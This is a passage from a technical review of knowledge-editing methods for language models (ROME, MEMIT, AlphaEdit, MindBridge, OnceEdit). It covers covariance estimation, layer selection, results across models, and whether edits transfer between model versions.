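Repeating an edit in a second model means redoing all the measurements behind the update. One layer and one second-moment matrix $C$ can serve every edit to that model, but each fact needs its own key $k_*$ and value $v_*$. Computing the key takes only a few passes through the network, but searching for the value takes longer. At the published rate of about two seconds per fact on GPT-2 XL, 10,000 facts would take about five and a half hours for each model of that size.

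$C$ has to be ready before the first edit. According to Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, MEMIT's original set-up runs about 44 million tokens of Wikipedia through the model for each edited layer. (The ROME paper's figure of 100,000 samples may count passages instead of single keys. At 440 tokens each, they would give the same total.)

Most of this work is unnecessary. Both methods invert a matrix built from $C$, and the inverse exists only if the sampled keys span the key space. GPT-2 XL therefore needs about 6,400 linearly independent keys and GPT-J about 16,384. Gupta and colleagues tested small multiples of this minimum. Using only the minimum gave worse edits, but using twice as many tokens nearly matched the full computation's CounterFact scores on the two GPT models, and using ten times as many did so on Llama-2-7B.

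| Model | Time for $C$ with 44 million tokens, all MEMIT layers | Tokens per layer that sufficed | Share of 44 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | about 7.5 hours | 12,800 | 0.03% |
| GPT-J | 36 hours | 32,768 | 0.07% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 hours | 110,080 | 0.25% |

The times are for one graphics card. With the smaller samples, computing $C$ takes seconds or minutes, and the search for values becomes the slowest step. When writing fewer than ten facts at once to Llama-2-7B, MEMIT needed a small correction to make the matrix invertible.

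These savings hold for single edits and batches of up to 1,024, as measured on the edited facts and their neighbours. Gupta and colleagues did not test long sequences of edits, or check whether a model edited using a $C$ estimated with less computation could still do mathematics or write code.

Those abilities depend on the text used to estimate $C$. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 MEMIT edits to the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2. The edited model scored 35.2% on the GSM8K mathematics problems when $C$ came from Wikipedia, and 48.5% when it came from a sample of the model's own pretraining text, though the edits worked slightly less well with the pretraining sample. Wikipedia contains little mathematics, so a $C$ estimated from it poorly protects the directions the model uses for mathematics.

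Most developers don't publish their training text, so Kwon and colleagues generated the sample with the model being edited, starting each passage from one random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K with $C$ computed from this sample and 10.9% with $C$ computed from Wikipedia. Generating the text takes about two hours per model. Using generated text also ties $C$ more closely to one model, because both the text and the keys come from it.

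### Choosing the layer

ROME's inventors used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then ran ROME on each at nine different layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

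Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing located the fact, although they should have if tracing had found the right place. At the sixth layer, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE facts, and for scores on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects.

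Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit to one layer can override the others' contributions. Tracing may therefore correctly identify where GPT-J stores the Eiffel Tower's location without showing where to edit it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a related conclusion about edits to activations. In their example, the best possible edits at randomly chosen places changed behaviour as effectively as training the whole model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was located where the edit was made.

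Someone re-editing a new model still has to choose a layer. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, on every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Gemma3-12B. On CounterFact, using the best single layer for all facts succeeded on 98.7% of them in GPT-2 XL and on practically all of them in the other two models. Choosing the best layer for each fact, with hindsight, gave 100% in all three. Within each model, the good layers were largely the same across datasets, but their position differed between models. One layer can therefore serve many facts, but it has to be found again for each new model.

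Datta and colleagues also offer a faster way to find it. For each layer $l$, they compute the gradient of the model's loss on the old answer and on the new one with respect to that layer's weights $\theta_l$, and add up the dot products over a set of sample facts:

$$\text{score}(l)=\sum_i \nabla_{\theta_l}\ell(\text{old}_i)\cdot\nabla_{\theta_l}\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

They edit the layer with the highest score, which is 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Compared with causal tracing, this improved overall scores on GPT-2 XL by an average of only 1.9% across datasets and editing methods, although the gain in editing success reached 19.2% on one dataset with Gemma3-12B.

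On zsRE, choosing layers by the gradient method instead of at random raised the direct success rate from 85% to 99% in GPT-2 XL and from 82% to 95% in Gemma3-12B. In Llama-2-7B, direct success stayed at about 96%, but the score on paraphrases rose from 81% to 90%.

### The same editor on different models

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, ran ROME and MEMIT on three fairly recent models and scored them on the same set of false facts. Besides the usual tests, they asked the edited models questions in ordinary chat form that required combining the new fact with an old one. Such a question might ask which country's capital has the Eiffel Tower. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 5, and the paper rescales these grades to 100.

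| Model | Editor | New answer | Paraphrases | New answer given to other questions about the subject | Combined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROME | 100.0% | 99.2% | 57.4% | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 100.0% | 99.4% | 72.9% | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | ROME | 99.2% | 95.1% | 50.9% | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | MEMIT | 98.9% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ROME | 100.0% | 98.6% | 67.3% | 65.8 |
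| Qwen3.5-9B | MEMIT | 100.0% | 99.2% | 75.3% | 60.8 |

Both procedures wrote the fact into every model. This is the clearest evidence that the procedures carry over between model families, whether or not the matrices they produce do. The next column counts cases where the new answer was more probable than the right one for an unrelated question about the same subject, such as "Rome" for the name of the tower's architect. This happened in at least half of all cases on every model, compared with 2% to 6% before editing.

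The scores on combined questions vary more. Ye and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' general reasoning ability. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from only four models, including a very small Qwen1.5. Answers also tended to earn either full marks or none, which the averages don't show. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of answers earned full marks and 24.2% earned none.

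The models differ more after long runs of edits. *ALOE* reports tests with up to 1,301 edits, in which ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their effect on CounterFact in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but still worked in Qwen3-8B. AlphaEdit's results also vary by model. Suresh and Hariharan measured 99.8% success on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-3B, but on Phi3-3.8B the procedure ran without errors and changed nothing useful. They suspect that Phi-3's weights are laid out differently from Llama's, which may have broken the step that locates the subject's last token. If so, the fault is in the software, but anyone editing many models would still have to find and fix it.

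### MindBridge: one memory and a projector for each model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named the problem "cross-model knowledge editing" in *MindBridge* and adapted their solution from vision-language models. These models usually combine an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. MindBridge treats edited facts as another kind of input, with their own encoder.

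The encoder is BERT, with 110 million parameters. Training it on the edited facts involves three tasks:

- filling in a masked subject, relation or object from the rest of the fact;
- compressing a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into one vector from which a second, frozen BERT can predict "Rome";
- telling prompts about edited facts from other prompts.

None of this involves the large language model. To connect one, Li and colleagues train a projector, a plain network with two layers, and leave both the encoder $E$ and the language model $F$ unchanged. The projector $P$ turns the encoder's vector into an input that goes in front of the prompt $p$, as if it were extra words:

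$$F^*(p)=F\big(P(E(p))\oplus p\big)$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two inputs. The projector's training rewards the new answer on edited facts and penalises any change in the model's predictions on unrelated ones. MindBridge thus never uses the language model's MLP keys, and it doesn't need a change of basis between two language models. Each projector learns directly which input vectors its own model turns into "Rome".

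The main test used 10,000 edits. The table gives the average of three CounterFact scores, for the edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated facts.

| Model | MindBridge | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.6 | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-J | 90.3 | 71.8 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.8 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

(The paper swaps MEMIT's GPT-2 XL averages for the two datasets. The table uses the average that matches the individual scores.) On zsRE, MindBridge averaged 77.3, 92.9 and 92.4 on the three models, again higher than both competing methods.

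Much of MindBridge's lead comes from paraphrases. On Llama 3, it gave the new answer to 83.4% of them, compared with 41.2% for MEMIT and 51.5% for AlphaEdit. MEMIT was slightly ahead on the edited prompts in GPT-J, with 95.8% against MindBridge's 94.6%. MindBridge did worse at preserving unrelated answers in GPT-2 XL, where only 38.2% stayed the same, compared with 66.3% for MEMIT. Li and colleagues also raised the number of zsRE edits to 60,000 on GPT-J and Llama 3, and the average changed little.

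Training a projector for a new model uses all the edited facts and their new answers, so the projector, though small, may learn some of the facts itself. The encoder's training clearly helps, because GPT-J produced the new answer for 71.3% of CounterFact facts when the encoder was trained on the first task alone and for 94.4% when it was trained on all three. But Li and colleagues did not try an ordinary BERT that had never seen the facts, a control that would show how much of the knowledge the encoder supplies. Another useful test would be to add new facts to the encoder and see whether an old projector can pass them on. If every addition requires new projectors, the advantage over re-editing is smaller than it seems.

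The paper does not report how long the projector takes to train or how much computation the method uses when it runs. Every prompt must also pass through BERT, which has about 1.4% as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, so the extra computation should be small.

### OnceEdit: one edited model that joins in the prediction

OnceEdit, introduced in *One for All* (2025), combines the probabilities that different models output for the next token. It fine-tunes TinyLlama-1.1B on the new facts, then uses it as a plug-in to adjust the predictions of much larger models. Full fine-tuning damages TinyLlama's other knowledge, so the plug-in also learns to produce a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets its influence on each prompt. The weight should be high for edited facts and low for everything else, so that the large model's predictions dominate on unrelated prompts.

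The two models have different vocabularies, so one can't simply average their probabilities. OnceEdit adopts a solution from an earlier method called DeePEn. It takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain as anchors and computes, separately in each model, the cosine similarity between every token's embedding and every anchor's. After normalisation these similarities form a matrix $R$, which re-expresses a prediction in terms of the anchors. With $p_s$ for the small model's prediction and $p_l$ for the large one's, the combined prediction is

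$$\bar p=\alpha\,p_sR_s+(1-\alpha)\,p_lR_l$$

Rotating a model's residual stream changes every coordinate but preserves the cosines within that model. The anchors therefore give the two models a common description without a fitted $Q$ or $T$, even though their embeddings have different lengths. A short gradient descent search then finds the prediction in the large model's own vocabulary that best matches the anchor with the highest combined probability.

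The main experiment inserted 1,000 facts. The scores below are again averages over edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated facts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | OnceEdit, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE | OnceEdit, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| GPT-J | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

For these scores, the models were given the earlier tokens of the correct answer when predicting each later one. When Llama-2-7B generated the zsRE answers without those tokens, MEMIT's average fell to 0.02, while OnceEdit's was 0.96. *One for All* doesn't include AlphaEdit. It reports averages of 0.05 or less for ROME, but its appendix lists five or six target layers, although ROME edits only one, so that comparison isn't very reliable.

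OnceEdit's weakness is that its plug-in also changes answers unrelated to the edits. With 200 edits on four newer models, 74% of zsRE edits succeeded on Llama3-70B and 90% to 93% on the other three. On CounterFact, however, only 16% to 25% of unrelated answers stayed the same. The prompts for those answers ask about subjects similar to the edited ones, so $\alpha$ is probably too high for a question about the Louvre when the edit concerns the Eiffel Tower.

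Moving OnceEdit to another large model requires a new pair of matrices but no training. According to the paper, this takes about as much computation as generating 683 to 973 tokens. ROME took 2.3 to 3.4 times as long as OnceEdit to edit each model, and 8.2 times as long for all three, since OnceEdit edits only once. MEMIT took more than 100 times as long, mainly because of the time spent computing $C$, according to the paper. The smaller samples used by Gupta and colleagues would remove most of that delay.

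In exchange for this speed, OnceEdit requires extra computation every time someone uses the model. Two models have to run for each prompt, and TinyLlama alone adds about a sixth to the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. For Llama-2-7B, each $R$ has about a billion entries, and every step of the search for the next token multiplies by one of these matrices. The paper acknowledges the plug-in's extra computation but doesn't report how much it slows the model. A ROME or MEMIT edit, once made, adds no computation when the model runs.

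### The claim that edits overfit to one model

Neither MindBridge nor OnceEdit has a published comparison with an external fact store of the kind that performed best in the tests by Ren and colleagues. Such a store is an obvious competitor because it doesn't need to be fitted to a particular model's weights.

Both papers also leave their premises about existing methods untested. Li and colleagues write that these methods "overfit to specific models", so that each new version of a model loses its edits. *One for All* argues more cautiously that they handle one model at a time and need different settings for each. Both papers score ROME and MEMIT by making fresh edits to every model. Neither paper takes an update matrix from one model, such as GPT-J, and adds it to another, so the low scores in their tables measure how well re-editing works with many facts rather than whether edits transfer.

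Li and colleagues give the example of a Llama model whose developers release an update. If the new version was trained further from the old one, an old edit may still work when copied over unchanged, as the weight changes from instruction tuning did between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Adding the old MEMIT matrix to the new version would take seconds and would be a useful baseline for any system meant to avoid re-editing.
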